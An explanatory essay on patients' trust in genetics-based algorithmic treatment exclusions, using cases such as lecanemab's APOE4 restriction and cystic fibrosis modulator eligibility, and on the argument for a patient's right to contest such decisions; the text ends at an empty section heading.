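# Patients' trust in automated treatment decisions based on genetics, and their demand to contest them

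## How a genetic profile and an algorithm come to decide a treatment

Pharmacogenetics is the study of how inherited differences affect people's responses to medicines. Variants in the gene for a liver enzyme can make an ordinary dose toxic for one patient and ineffective for another, and doctors can test for many such variants before prescribing. Cancer doctors also test the tumour, which acquires mutations and patterns of gene activity that the rest of the body lacks. A patient's genetic profile consists of the inherited variants, tumour mutations or gene-activity measurements that clinicians use to predict the patient's response to treatment.

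Medicine that sorts patients in this way is called precision medicine. Grauman, Ancillotti and colleagues (2023), in *Precision cancer medicine and the doctor-patient relationship*, reviewed 35 articles on how it affects the relationship between cancer patients and their doctors. They point out that doctors can consider a targeted cancer drug only if they find the matching mutation, so only some patients qualify, and that these drugs are often the last line of treatment. A patient may not be offered a drug because a test or algorithm classes them as unsuitable. Whether patients should trust such an exclusion, and what they should be able to do about it, depends a good deal on who or what made the decision and at what stage.

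### From a blood sample to a yes or no

A 70-year-old with early Alzheimer's disease might ask a memory clinic in the European Union about lecanemab. The drug, which Eisai and Biogen sell as Leqembi, is an antibody that removes plaques of the protein amyloid beta from the brain. It also causes brain swelling or bleeding in some patients, and the risk depends on a gene called APOE.

The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of Product Characteristics*, the official terms of use that doctors call the label, requires the clinic to counsel the patient and obtain consent before testing the gene. A nurse then draws blood and labels the tube. In the laboratory, technicians extract DNA and run an assay on two single-letter positions in APOE. The instrument produces a signal, often a fluorescence reading, which software converts into letters. The letters at the two positions together identify which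 of three common forms of the gene (ε2, ε3 or ε4) the patient carries. Everyone inherits one copy from each parent, so the result is a pair, such as ε3/ε4.

Interpretation is the step of working out what a variant means for the patient. For APOE this is simple, because the laboratory counts the ε4 copies (usually written APOE4) and trial data link each count to a level of risk. For other genes it can be the hardest step. Grauman and colleagues note that genomic tests also find variants of uncertain significance, which are DNA changes whose effect nobody yet knows.

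Next, a rule converts the interpreted result into a class. A patient with no copies or one copy of APOE4 qualifies for lecanemab, and a patient with two copies does not. This rule is a complete algorithm, even though it needs no computer. An algorithm's output is the score, class or recommendation that a rule or statistical model produces from a patient's data.

The output goes to a clinician, who must also confirm on a separate test that amyloid is present, obtain a brain scan no more than six months old, and rule out anticoagulant treatment, poorly controlled bleeding disorders and signs of earlier bleeding in the brain. If the patient passes these checks, doctor and patient still have to decide whether to go ahead, ideally by weighing the clinical evidence together with the patient's own values in shared decision-making. There is much less to discuss with a patient who has two copies.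 Doctors can often prescribe a medicine outside its label, but the regulator has made this harder with lecanemab. Every patient must start treatment through a central registration system, part of a controlled access programme that the company has to run partly to prevent off-label use.

The decision to pay for a treatment is separate from the regulator's decision to authorise it. In October 2025 Health Canada authorised lecanemab, with conditions, for people with no copy or one copy of APOE4. Four months later Canada's Drug Agency, which advises the public drug plans, issued a draft recommendation against reimbursing it, and Eisai (2026) objected publicly. The agency's final advice in August favoured reimbursement, as Eisai announced in *Final CDA-AMC Recommendation Brings Canadians with Early-Stage Alzheimer's Disease One Step Closer* (2026), but payment still had to be negotiated. A Canadian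 with one copy therefore spent most of a year genetically eligible for a drug that no public plan had agreed to fund.

### Why Europe excludes people with two copies of APOE4

The European Medicines Agency first refused lecanemab altogether, on 25 July 2024. Its *Approval of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)* (2024), a public question-and-answer document, gives the reasons. The main trial compared the drug with placebo in 1,795 people over 18 months and scored their symptoms on a scale from 0 to 18, where higher means worse. Scores rose by 1.21 points on lecanemab and by 1.66 on placebo. The agency's committee considered that difference too small to justify the risk of amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), which are swelling and bleeding seen on brain scans.

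Eisai asked for a re-examination and proposed excluding patients with two copies of APOE4. It resubmitted the trial data without the 274 participants in that group. Among treated patients, the rate of the swelling form fell from 12.6% to 8.9%, and that of the bleeding form from 16.9% to 12.9%. On 14 November 2024 the committee recommended approval for patients with one copy or none. The European Commission then asked it to consider newer safety information. The committee upheld its opinion in February 2025, and the Commission authorised the drug on 15 April 2025. The European Medicines Agency's *Leqembi* page still showed the restriction in August 2026, after the latest procedure affecting the product information on 11 June.

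The case for the restriction is that risk rises steeply with the number of APOE4 copies a patient carries. In trial figures from the European Medicines Agency, ARIA of any kind, including cases that only a scan could detect, occurred in 13% of treated patients with no copy, 19% with one and 45% with two. The rates on placebo were 4%, 9% and 22%, so the disease itself accounts for part of the difference. Swelling that caused symptoms occurred in 9% of treated patients with two copies and 2% of those with one. Serious events were rarer, at about 3% and 1%.

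Before the authorisation, the patient organisation Alzheimer Europe (2025) wrote to the EU health commissioner that people with two copies and those on anticoagulants were at greatest risk of harmful side effects. So the facts behind the exclusion are not really in dispute. But the same figures mean that roughly 97 of every 100 treated patients with two copies had no serious ARIA event, and the genotype does not distinguish them from the other three. The rule treats everyone with two copies alike, and they make up about 15% of people with Alzheimer's disease.

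It is harder to say how much these patients lose by being excluded. The gap between drug and placebo was 0.45 points in the whole trial and 0.53 points without the two-copy patients. Weighting those figures by headcount gives an average benefit close to zero for the 274 two-copy patients. This is rough arithmetic on a small subgroup, and the agency described the benefits in the full and restricted populations as in line with each other. If the estimate is roughly right, the excluded group as a whole loses little, though that may not be true of every person in it.

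The US indication for lecanemab has no genetic limit and covers adults with early Alzheimer's disease, according to Eisai's *FDA Approves LEQEMBI IQLIK® (lecanemab-irmb) Subcutaneous Injection as an Initiation Dose* (2026). The label did gain a boxed warning about ARIA and a statement that APOE4 testing "should be performed" before treatment, according to *Eisai/Biogen’s Leqembi*, Pink Sheet's trade-press report on the drug's full US approval. A patient with two copies of APOE4 therefore remains eligible in the US, after testing and a discussion of risk, but falls outside the European indication. The same European committee applied the same restriction to donanemab, Eli Lilly's rival drug, as Fierce Pharma reported in *Europe's CHMP gives thumbs-up to Lilly's Kisunla and Gilead's long-acting PrEP drug*.

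### Fixed rules, models and the clinician

The lecanemab rule has one input and one threshold. Many pharmacogenetic tests, which look for inherited variants that affect how a person processes or responds to a drug, are used in similar rules. Carriers of the variant HLA-B\*57:01 risk a dangerous hypersensitivity reaction to the HIV drug abacavir, so doctors test for it and avoid the drug in carriers. Variants in the gene DPYD leave some people unable to break down fluoropyrimidines, a common family of chemotherapy drugs, and in 2020 European regulators recommended testing before treatment. Testing more genes does not necessarily make the rules more complicated. Valz Gris, Cristiano and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-emptive pharmacogenetic testing in Italy*, describe a trial in seven European countries that used a panel of 50 variants across 12 genes, but observe that most guidelines still deal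 with one gene and one drug at a time. A panel used that way applies a set of simple rules, and a patient with a copy of the guideline can check any of them.

A statistical model works differently. In the simplest version it multiplies each input (a variant, the activity of a gene, the patient's age, a blood count) by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a cut-off:

$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n, \qquad \text{exclude if score} < t$$

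Developers fit the weights $w$ to data from earlier patients, and somebody chooses the cut-off $t$. More elaborate machine-learning models let the inputs interact, so that the effect of one variant depends on everything else in the record. With either kind of model, there may be no single fact about the patient that explains the result. In *Personalizing precision medicine*, Grauman, Kontro and colleagues (2023) interviewed patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-moving blood cancer, for a European project. The project aims to build a model of the more elaborate kind that integrates features of the disease, the available treatments and the patient's preferences.

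How much a human still decides is a separate question from how complex the algorithm is. Decision support is software that advises a clinician, who remains responsible for the decision. A solely automated decision, a category defined in law, has significant effects and is made without meaningful human involvement. Many arrangements fall between the two, such as a prescribing system that blocks an order until the doctor types in a reason. Simple rules do not necessarily leave more to humans. An insurer's computer could reject a claim automatically because one field in a form contains "two copies", while a model with thousands of inputs might only offer a suggestion to a specialist.

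Most genetics-based exclusions today come from clinicians applying drug labels and guidelines, not from software that decides by itself. This is an inference from how testing works in practice rather than a count of refusals, but the signs all support it. Valz Gris and colleagues name the bodies whose guidance doctors follow, chiefly the Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium in the United States and the Dutch Pharmacogenetics Working Group, and describe recommendations from drug regulators as a major reason why hospitals start testing. Software to combine genes with diet, illness and other medicines exists, but researchers are still investigating whether it works in practice. In cancer care, a molecular tumour board often considers whether a patient is eligible for targeted drugs. This panel of specialists reviews the genetic analysis alongside other facts about the patient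 and makes a recommendation.

None of this guarantees the patient much flexibility. In the lecanemab case, people carry out every stage, but the European label allows the treating doctor no discretion on genotype.

### How a working test still excludes the wrong people

A hypothetical example shows how a genetic test can exclude patients from treatment. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same disease, and a drug would help 400 of them. A genetic test correctly identifies 90% of the responders (its sensitivity) and 80% of the non-responders (its specificity). The clinic offers the drug only to patients the test identifies as responders.

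| | Would respond | Would not respond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the drug | 360 | 120 | 480 |
| Excluded | 40 | 480 | 520 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The test excludes 520 people. This is the right result for 480 of them, because the drug would only have exposed them to its side effects. The other 40, or 7.7% of those excluded, would have benefited, so they are false exclusions. Without the test, the clinic would have treated all 1,000 patients, 600 of them without benefit.

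The 7.7% depends on how many people the drug can help as well as on the test itself. If only 100 of the 1,000 would respond, the same test excludes 730 people, 10 of them (1.4%) wrongly. If 700 would respond, it excludes 310, and 70 of those (22.6%) lose a drug that would have worked. A hospital that adopts a test from another country, or uses it at another stage of the disease, can therefore have a very different share of false exclusions even when the test performs as advertised.

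Even when the test works as intended, it wrongly excludes some patients who would respond, because a genetic profile holds only part of what determines a response. Valz Gris and colleagues list diet, smoking, alcohol, other illnesses and other medicines among the things that alter how the body handles a drug, sometimes so much that a patient's actual metabolism differs from what would be predicted from their genes. Two people with identical profiles can therefore respond differently, but a test that uses only the profile will give them the same result. If the result is a score, and the scores of responders and non-responders overlap, no cut-off can separate the two groups completely. Lowering the cut-off means the clinic misses fewer responders but treats more people who will not benefit.

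Neither an excluded patient nor their doctor can know whether the patient is one of the 40 or one of the 480. All 520 receive the same result, and only their response to the drug, which they do not take, would distinguish the two groups. Researchers can estimate the proportion of patients in each group by treating some regardless of their results, but this does not identify which of the patients turned away by the clinic belong to which group. With a drug like lecanemab, even treatment would not show which group a patient belongs to, because a patient who declines slowly might have done so without the drug.

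A malfunction, by contrast, is a departure from how the system was meant to work, such as swapped labels on two tubes, a shift in a laboratory's measurements or a software bug. Suppose a new batch of chemicals slightly lowers everyone's score, so that the share of responders the test classifies correctly falls to 70%, while the share of non-responders it classifies correctly rises to 90%. The test then excludes 660 people. Of these, 120 would have benefited, three times as many as before, but the wording of each patient's letter has not changed.

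The difference affects how someone can challenge a result. If someone swapped the tubes, testing a fresh sample will probably reveal the mistake. If the patient is one of the original 40, repeating the test will usually give the same result, because the laboratory read the genes correctly the first time. To get a different decision, that patient needs evidence the test did not use, or a doctor who is free to try the drug anyway.

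## Why patients object to being refused treatment on an algorithm's output alone

Most patients who object to this kind of exclusion do not oppose the technology. In 2021 and early 2022, for example, Grauman and colleagues interviewed 16 leukaemia patients aged 24 to 79 (seven in Finland, five in Germany and four in Italy). Hardly any had heard of precision medicine, so the interviewer read out a description and asked for their reaction. Most thought it made sense and hoped it would spare them drugs that would not work. Many said they would trust the algorithms. "I don't have any competence in that," one said. "But I do have trust."

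Patients also wanted the doctor to be able to decide against the algorithm. They thought a doctor could consider things nobody had entered into the computer, such as how the patient lives, and they highly valued the doctor's gut feeling. They also recognised that an algorithm might limit their choice of treatments. One patient imagined hearing "you don't fit into the algorithm, so we won't treat you" and called it rubbish. This patient had gone to hospital only because their mother was worried, learned on arrival that leaving would mean death, and started treatment the next day. About 30% of people with acute myeloid leukaemia survive for five years, but only 5% to 10% of elderly patients do.

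The patients in the study were responding to a hypothetical refusal, because the project was still developing its model. Their praise for doctors may also be slightly inflated. The Finnish patients were interviewed by the haematologist who had treated them, and they may have found it hard to say that a computer could do their doctor's job. Grauman and colleagues considered this problem and report that the Finnish patients were as willing to criticise as the Italians and Germans.

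People with depression reacted similarly to a different tool. *Factors influencing patient decision-making on a multimodal precision medicine algorithm for depression* (Glaser, Zang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 11 focus groups with 44 patients in Germany, Poland and Italy. The study is part of PROMPT, a project developing an algorithm that combines genetic, clinical and sex-related data to estimate how likely someone is to respond to antidepressants. At present doctors find out by trying one drug after another, and up to 30% of patients do not respond adequately to at least two. Many participants had been through this and wished the algorithm had existed sooner. Some would have welcomed even a negative prediction, because they could have stopped changing pills and tried psychotherapy or something else.

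Other participants worried that a negative prediction would make them lose treatment options, or that a doctor would give up on an effective drug because of a single test. One spoke of being genetically "doomed". Another thought the algorithm might miss "some little thing" in their medical history. Glaser and colleagues side with these patients on the practical question, saying that someone who wants an antidepressant despite a low predicted chance of success should have that option. However, the tool was hypothetical, as in the leukaemia study, and some participants had misunderstood it, including a few who believed it could diagnose depression.

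Patients who object are making several separate claims, some much stronger than others, and distrust of machines does not explain them all.

### Something the algorithm missed

Psychiatric patients often worry that everything else about them will be ignored in favour of a biological test. Rose, Papoulias and colleagues (2015), in *Service users’ and carers’ views on research towards stratified medicine in psychiatry*, ran focus groups with 18 people who had treatment-resistant schizophrenia and eight parents of patients. Participants liked the idea of matching drugs to biology. One parent compared existing practice to an optician who hands over a box of glasses and asks the customer to come back in a week. But participants also feared that researchers would focus too much on biology and too little on social circumstances and personal experience.

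An omission matters, however, only if the missing fact would have changed the prediction. Patients have good grounds for complaint if the algorithm ignores other medicines and they take one that interferes with the drug, but much weaker grounds if they only feel different from the average patient.

The best evidence for this objection comes from cystic fibrosis, where the algorithm was a single rule. The disease is caused by variants in the CFTR gene, whose protein helps to move salt and water through the body's organs. A combination of three drugs, elexacaftor, tezacaftor and ivacaftor (sold as Kaftrio or Trikafta), makes the faulty protein work better. European regulators at first approved it only for people with at least one copy of the most common variant, F508del. *The expanded French compassionate programme for elexacaftor-tezacaftor-ivacaftor use* (2024) describes a scheme in which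 French doctors gave it to people without that variant. More than half of them responded, and most of the responders also had no variant on the longer American list of approved ones. The follow-up was fairly short, but the European rule was wrong for most people in this group.

Laboratory results were similar. *Progress of personalized medicine of cystic fibrosis* describes a screen of 605 other CFTR variants in rat cells, in which 496 responded to the combination. Until the European Medicines Agency widened the label in April 2025, patients with one of those variants depended on their doctor negotiating with their insurer case by case. The agency now accepts anyone with at least one variant outside class I, which destroys the protein's function. It also accepts tests on miniature gut tissue grown from the patient's own cells, according to *Characterization of two ultra-rare CFTR variants,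 P.Leu999del and P.Glu1104Lys*. Cell tests can also miss patients who would respond. *Effectiveness of elexacaftor-tezacaftor-ivacaftor in people with cystic fibrosis carrying non-F508del variants*, a letter from Brazil, cites patients who improved even though their variants had failed in the rat cells.

The old rule also excluded a much larger share of patients in some populations than in others. *Evolving Cystic Fibrosis Therapy* reports registry figures showing that about 13% of patients across 39 European countries were ineligible for this family of drugs in 2021. In Turkey the figure was 43.5%.

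These patients had an unusually good case, for two reasons. Their exclusion seems to have come largely from a shortage of clinical data on rare variants, and much less from evidence that the drug failed in people who had them. Doctors could also test whether the drug helped a particular patient, and clinics commonly start it for a pilot period and measure whether the CFTR protein is working better before committing to it. Neither reason applies to someone with two copies of APOE4 who wants lecanemab, because the main trial included such patients and a short course would not show whether the drug was working.

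Many of the PROMPT participants dealt with the risk of a missed factor by setting a standard. They would trust the algorithm only if it was more than 80% or even 90% accurate, and one said that at 70/30 they would rather just try the drug. This sounds reasonable, but overall accuracy tells an excluded patient very little. The earlier hypothetical test on 1,000 patients shows why:

| | Overall accuracy | Share of excluded patients who would have responded |
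|---|---|---|
| 400 would respond, test working | 84% | 7.7% |
| 400 would respond, faulty batch of chemicals | 82% | 18.2% |
| 700 would respond, test working | 87% | 22.6% |

All three rows meet the 80% standard. The faulty batch triples the number of false exclusions but lowers accuracy by only two points, and refusals are least trustworthy in the most accurate row. These patients need the figure in the last column, which they would have to ask for separately.

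### Who sets the cut-off

Better data would not remove every objection. Suppose an algorithm's output is exactly right, and a patient has a 10% chance of responding to a drug. Somebody still has to decide whether 10% is worth it. In the simplest model, treatment is worth taking when

$$p \times B > C$$

where $p$ is the chance of a response, $B$ is how much the patient would value a response compared with the next best option, and $C$ is the burden they bear whether or not the drug works. The patient should therefore accept any chance above $C/B$. A fixed cut-off applies a single value of that ratio to everyone. If the rule excludes people below 20%, a patient whose own threshold is 5% loses a treatment that was worth having at 10%. A patient whose threshold is 30% may get an offer they do not want, but they can turn it down. An excluded patient has no equivalent way to say yes.

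The leukaemia patients differed in the trade-offs they would make. They put the chance of a cure above nearly everything else, and could accept low odds and experimental drugs when standard treatment had failed. But one young mother preferred a longer, milder course as an outpatient because she could be with her child. Another patient, who had seen people survive with severe chronic side effects, wondered where to draw the line if survival meant being unable to walk. Grauman and colleagues conclude that patients' trade-offs may conflict with those of doctors and algorithms, and that care is not really personalised unless someone weighs the patients' trade-offs.

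This is probably the patients' best general argument, because it holds even when the test works perfectly. Addressing it does not necessarily require a human to overrule the output, though. Some interviewees suggested building patients' preferences into the algorithm, which would give each person their own cut-off. Others wanted a more meaningful conversation with the doctor before treatment began.

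Desperation fits the same model. When the alternative is death, $B$ is enormous, so it can be rational to accept a great deal of suffering for a small chance. But desperate people may be wrong about $p$. The participants in *Patient perspectives on molecular tumor profiling*, adults with advanced cancer who were about to have their tumours tested, expected the result to lead to a successful drug, although they had heard that this was unlikely. The leukaemia patients often had to agree to treatment while still in shock from the diagnosis, and some read the written information only afterwards. Grauman and colleagues doubt that such patients fully understand the risks they say they would take. A doctor can correct a patient's mistaken idea of the odds, but only the patient can supply the other two numbers in the model.

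A weaker version of the argument from desperation is that treatment can comfort patients even if it doesn't work. In their review of precision cancer medicine, Grauman and colleagues discuss a 2010 study by Sinding and others, in which patients accepted treatments that were unlikely to help. This let them feel they had tried everything, which would make a recurrence easier to bear. Sinding's team suggested that it also relieved patients of feeling responsible if the cancer came back. These comforts are real, but a useless drug would provide them just as well, so they do little to justify a toxic one.

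The trade-off argument is harder to sustain for lecanemab. *Attitudes of specialist memory-clinic patients with early symptomatic Alzheimer’s disease towards lecanemab*, a European survey, found that 230 of 281 patients (81.9%) said they would want the drug. The number fell to 172 (61.2%), still a majority, when patients were asked to suppose they had two copies of APOE4.

But if the benefit $B$ is zero, the drug isn't worth taking under the model, however much risk a patient is willing to accept. *Clinical efficacy of anti‐amyloid antibodies in apolipoprotein E ε4 homozygotes* reports that among trial participants with two copies of ε4, the results leaned towards placebo for lecanemab and towards treatment for donanemab, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. A patient who hopes to overturn this exclusion because of their own values would first have to show that the drug probably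 has some benefit, and nobody has shown that yet.

The model also counts only the burdens on the patient being treated. When a public plan pays for the drug or the hospital is short of beds, other patients bear some of the burden too.

### "Doomed"

The Polish participant who talked about being doomed described a result that would be "something you can't get out of". This is genetic determinism, the belief that a person's genes fix what will happen to them. It is a mistake to apply that belief to the PROMPT algorithm, because the output is only a probability and concerns response to medication, not recovery from depression. Psychotherapy also remains available whatever the result. One German participant said that living with a probability was better than "being faced with a finality".

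Participants pointed out that antidepressants work partly because people expect them to, and that a negative prediction might take away that benefit. Glaser and colleagues make a related point about the nocebo effect, in which a patient does worse because they expect to. If so, telling someone they are unlikely to respond might make them a little less likely to respond, and the prediction would seem more accurate than it was.

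How much a bad result would upset patients seems to depend on when they hear it. One participant said it would be worse to hear at the start that treatment was not going to work. Some who had already tried many drugs without success thought confirmation would be useful, or at least not very upsetting. The fear of losing hope therefore matters mostly for deciding when to test and how to explain the result. It is a poor reason to prescribe a drug that will not work, because the patient would still lose hope when the drug failed and would have the side effects in the meantime.

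Refusal affects patients differently when they have no other treatment left. In the cancer review, Grauman and colleagues report that patients may feel abandoned when they learn they are ineligible, and that a negative test can bring an "unwelcomed certainty". Doctors described patients as disappointed and angry, partly because media coverage and advertising had led them to expect too much. These claims deserve some caution because they come mostly from professionals. The point about certainty comes from two studies of clinicians, and the claim about abandonment comes from a French account of work with patient representatives, which involved no formal analysis.

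Studies that asked patients directly found a milder reaction. In *Return of comprehensive tumour genomic profiling results to advanced cancer patients*, Best, Bartley and colleagues (2022) interviewed 37 Australians with advanced cancer and few or no treatment options left, within two weeks of their results. For 12 of them, the test had found nothing that a drug could target. Some were disappointed, including one who had been "hoping against all odds", but most were stoical and did not regret the test, because they had wanted to pursue every possibility. Their doctors had taken care to keep expectations low, which may explain some of the calm. The same team had earlier found more distress among patients with no usable result than among those who had one.

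Very few studies have followed people whom a genetic rule has excluded from a drug that works for others. *A qualitative exploration of the experiences of adults with cystic fibrosis* (Mwelwa, Hobson and colleagues, 2025) covers seven, six in Britain and one in Australia, all genetically unable to benefit from the triple combination. Five had at first believed it would help them. Some learned only when the drug came out that earlier tests had misidentified their variants and that they were not eligible. One participant, whose health was getting worse, blocked words related to the disease on social media to avoid other people's recovery stories. Another doubted that anyone would research a drug for so few patients.

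The two healthiest participants, however, did not feel forgotten, and one said they had moved on completely. Little of the participants' anger was about the genotype rule. They complained about research money, media coverage and patchy information from clinics, and they hoped for a drug that would work on their own variants. *Psychological impact of genetic eligibility for CFTR modulator therapy in children* cites research in which patients without access to these drugs had higher rates of depression and anxiety than those with access. But the drugs also make people physically healthier, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of exclusion from the effect of remaining ill.

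This distress doesn't show that an exclusion was mistaken, because a correct refusal is distressing too. It is also unclear how common the worry is among patients in general. *Patients' perspectives related to ethical issues and risks in precision medicine* (Ahmed, Constantinidou and Chatzittofis, 2023) reviewed 24 studies with 7,082 participants. Privacy came up in 16 of the studies and the accuracy of tests in three. The review sorted patients' concerns into eight themes, and refusal of treatment was not one of them. Patients may seldom think about it, or researchers may seldom ask.

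### A person who could have decided otherwise

The leukaemia patients generally did not want to make the treatment decision themselves. Most felt they lacked the knowledge, and one preferred not to be involved at all. They wanted information mainly to prepare themselves and understand what was happening. Although they were not quite asking for control, they wanted the decision to rest with a doctor who had met them, would answer questions, and was free to overrule the algorithm. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review of 19 studies, found this wish to be common among cancer patients, who generally support AI when it complements a doctor's judgement.

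Pär Segerdahl, who wrote about the leukaemia interviews on The Ethics Blog, was reminded of Kafka's officials, who pass judgment without telling the accused the charge. He admits the comparison is dramatic, but it captures part of the complaint. The patient will probably never meet the person who chose the cut-off or the person who decided to apply it, and the doctor who delivers the news may have had no say in either decision.

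Models whose workings nobody can explain may not be the main reason patients object, although writers on medical AI often blame them. Grauman and colleagues' cancer review found worry that such models would blur responsibility for decisions, but no actual case of this from cancer clinics. Any doctor can explain in one sentence the European rule that excludes patients with two copies of APOE4 from lecanemab treatment, yet those patients still have nobody in the clinic who can change the decision.

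Giving doctors the power to overrule the algorithm may not produce the individual judgement that patients have in mind. Some of the doctors in the review rejected allocating treatment by predicted benefit because they felt every patient deserves a chance. Some avoided ordering a test so they could carry on treating regardless. In a German study that the review discusses, doctors said they would rather treat people who could not benefit than miss someone who could.

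A patient facing refusal would be lucky to have a doctor who nearly always says yes, but such a doctor is not looking for a detail the algorithm missed or asking what this patient would trade for a small chance of benefit. In the hypothetical clinic where 400 of 1,000 patients would respond, a doctor who overruled every exclusion would give the drug to 40 patients it would help and 480 it could not.

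## The case for a right to contest the decision

A doctor who overrules every exclusion makes the test pointless. A right to contest is narrower because it would let a patient who suspects a mistake require the hospital to examine the decision and change it if it is wrong.

Patients have asked for something like a right to contest. *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports on 15 focus groups with 87 patients in the United States, held between November 2019 and February 2020. Each group discussed possible medical uses of AI for 90 minutes. Most participants were hopeful about the technology, but they wanted to be able to dispute an algorithm's recommendation and correct it if they thought it was wrong. They were also uncomfortable relying solely on a recommendation whose reasons they could not evaluate.

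Some of their worries came from experience. One participant had checked their medical record online and found procedures that had never happened. Another, who had worked in the medical equipment industry, said the one thing you can guarantee about electronics is that "they will fail". Others feared that insurers would pay only for what the machine recommended, which comes close to excluding patients based on an algorithm's output alone.

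However, none of the participants knew of AI having affected their own care. Richardson and colleagues also do not report how many wanted to be able to dispute a recommendation. Nearly half had worked in healthcare or health science, so they may have felt more able than most people to argue with a hospital.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, combined 25 interview and focus-group studies totalling 528 participants. Patients did not know whether the developer, the hospital or the clinician would be responsible for a malfunction, which made them wary of the technology. "If it learns wrong, who corrects it?" asked a participant in a Norwegian study of prostate cancer diagnosis. The review also finds that patients want a way to object when a decision rests on flawed data or assumptions, but its only supporting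 quotation comes from the American focus groups, so it adds little independent evidence on this point.

Patients' demand to contest these decisions is real, though nobody seems to have measured how common it is. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have made the most detailed argument that hospitals should meet it.

### Four things to challenge

In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that patients should get whatever explanation they need to contest an AI diagnosis. People commonly demand that medical AI be explainable, but explanations can vary widely. A hospital could tell a patient only that a machine made the diagnosis from health data, or it could try to show why the diagnosis was scientifically the best account of every sign and symptom. EU data protection law already mentions a right to contest some automated decisions, but Ploug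 and Holm consider a right merely to say "I disagree" to be empty. They therefore interpret explainability as "effective contestability".

They think a patient should be able to challenge the use of personal data, possible bias, the system's performance, and the way the work is divided between the system and clinicians. The reasons are that people have a right to privacy and a right to protect themselves against harm and discrimination. For each kind of challenge they list the information a patient would need, 13 items in all. Their article is about diagnosis, but the list carries over to a patient excluded on a genetic profile:

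| What the patient challenges | What the patient would need to know |
|---|---|
| Use of personal data | Which variants and other facts the algorithm used; which sample, laboratory and records they came from |
| Possible bias | Whose data the developers learned from; who decided which of those people had responded to the drug; what tests for bias anyone has run |
| Performance | How often the algorithm excludes people wrongly; how researchers measured that; which inputs led to this exclusion; what the alternatives are and how likely they are to work; what would make the hospital reconsider |
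| Division of labour | What the algorithm decided; what clinicians decided; who is responsible |

An individual patient probably has the best chance of success when contesting the data. If a nurse swapped two tubes, the report will show another person's genotype under the patient's name, with no sign of the error. But a patient who knows which sample the laboratory used, and when it was taken, can at least ask for a new one. Laboratories do make such mistakes, as some of the adults with cystic fibrosis found out. Contesting the data on privacy grounds is less useful to someone who wants treatment. A European patient who withdraws their APOE result does not become eligible for lecanemab, because the clinic must know the genotype before prescribing the drug.

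Bias is much harder to see from one refusal. Ploug and Holm cite a widely used American prediction algorithm with a racial bias. Correcting that bias would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. They suggest that a hospital could sometimes check an individual case by altering the inputs and seeing whether the output changes. This would work for a model that uses ethnicity or a proxy for it, but not for the old European rule for cystic fibrosis drugs. That rule was based only on variants, so changing a Turkish patient's recorded ethnicity would have made no difference. The problem was the shortage of clinical data on rarer variants, and a patient could have exposed it only by asking whose data supported the rule.

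Ploug and Holm concede that it makes little sense to contest a decision just because the system might be inaccurate. Every system is sometimes wrong, and pointing this out does not identify what anyone should have considered instead. They therefore ask for the key inputs, the alternatives and the conditions for reconsidering the decision, as well as performance figures. Those figures include the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. A patient's doctor could use them to work out the share of excluded patients who would have responded, which overall accuracy does not show.

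The conditions for reconsidering a decision vary widely. A patient with a rare cystic fibrosis variant can now cite a laboratory test on their own gut tissue. A patient with two copies of APOE4 will always have them, so an honest hospital would have to tell them that, barring a laboratory error, nothing about their own case could reopen the decision. New trial evidence might, but the patient cannot produce it.

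Patients who know who decided what also know where to complain. If a specialist followed a model's suggestion but was free to ignore it, the patient can ask the specialist to reconsider. If the rule is in the drug's label, arguing with the specialist is pointless, because the regulator would have to change the rule, and regulators do not hear appeals from individual patients about their genotype.

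### What the right would cost

Not every patient would receive the whole list. Ploug and Holm expect most to be satisfied with their clinician's explanation. The only duty that applies in every case is to tell the patient that an AI system gave advice and that the clinician used it. Developers and hospitals must have the rest ready in case a patient contests the decision. Hospitals must also train staff to explain it and to help patients work out whether they have good grounds to contest.

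Even the minimal duty may be hard to enforce. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* doubts that hospitals will tell patients about the use of AI, since there is no precedent for asking their permission before using a technology. A doctor may also not mention a drug that the patient does not qualify for, and a patient who has never heard of the drug won't know there is a decision to contest. To help such patients, the duty would have to cover both the use of an algorithm and the treatment it ruled out.

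The two philosophers later attached four conditions to the right. It must rest on moral values, protect patients' rights effectively, be proportionate to the burden it may place on others, and apply a more general right to contest medical decisions. The last condition addresses the objection that they hold machines to a higher standard than doctors. Doctors can also be biased or mistaken, and nobody can fully reconstruct their reasoning. A patient therefore has a similar claim when a doctor refuses treatment on a hunch, although requests for training data would apply only to machines.

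Proportionality limits what a patient can demand. In the hypothetical clinic, staff would need time to collect the information in the table, but most of it would be the same for all 520 excluded patients. Repeating the test would require one more assay for each patient who doubted the result. Giving the drug to everyone who objected would be far more expensive and could expose up to 480 people to side effects with no benefit. Proportionality therefore supports a right to have the decision checked much more strongly than a right to the drug.

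A right to contest decisions might also require less accurate models. Some researchers count a model as explainable only if a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time, which would rule out many of the best-performing models. Ploug and Holm reply that contestability requires much less. They argue that a patient needs to know how developers built and tested the model and which inputs mattered most, and that providing this information does not make the model worse. Their argument is convincing for the information about development and testing, but less so for the inputs. Finding out which inputs produced a particular output is difficult with a complex model, and critics dispute whether the available methods identify them correctly.

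Ploug and Holm also argue that stronger requirements than theirs may be reasonable where a decision weighs a person's interests against those of others, as in court and lending decisions. They treat healthcare as different because decisions there must be in the patient's best interest. That holds for a refusal meant to spare the patient from brain bleeding, but a refusal meant to save money for a public plan or an insurer weighs the patient's interests against those of others. By their own reasoning, a patient refused treatment to save money should be entitled to more than the 13 items.

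### A reason in terms of the patient's own values

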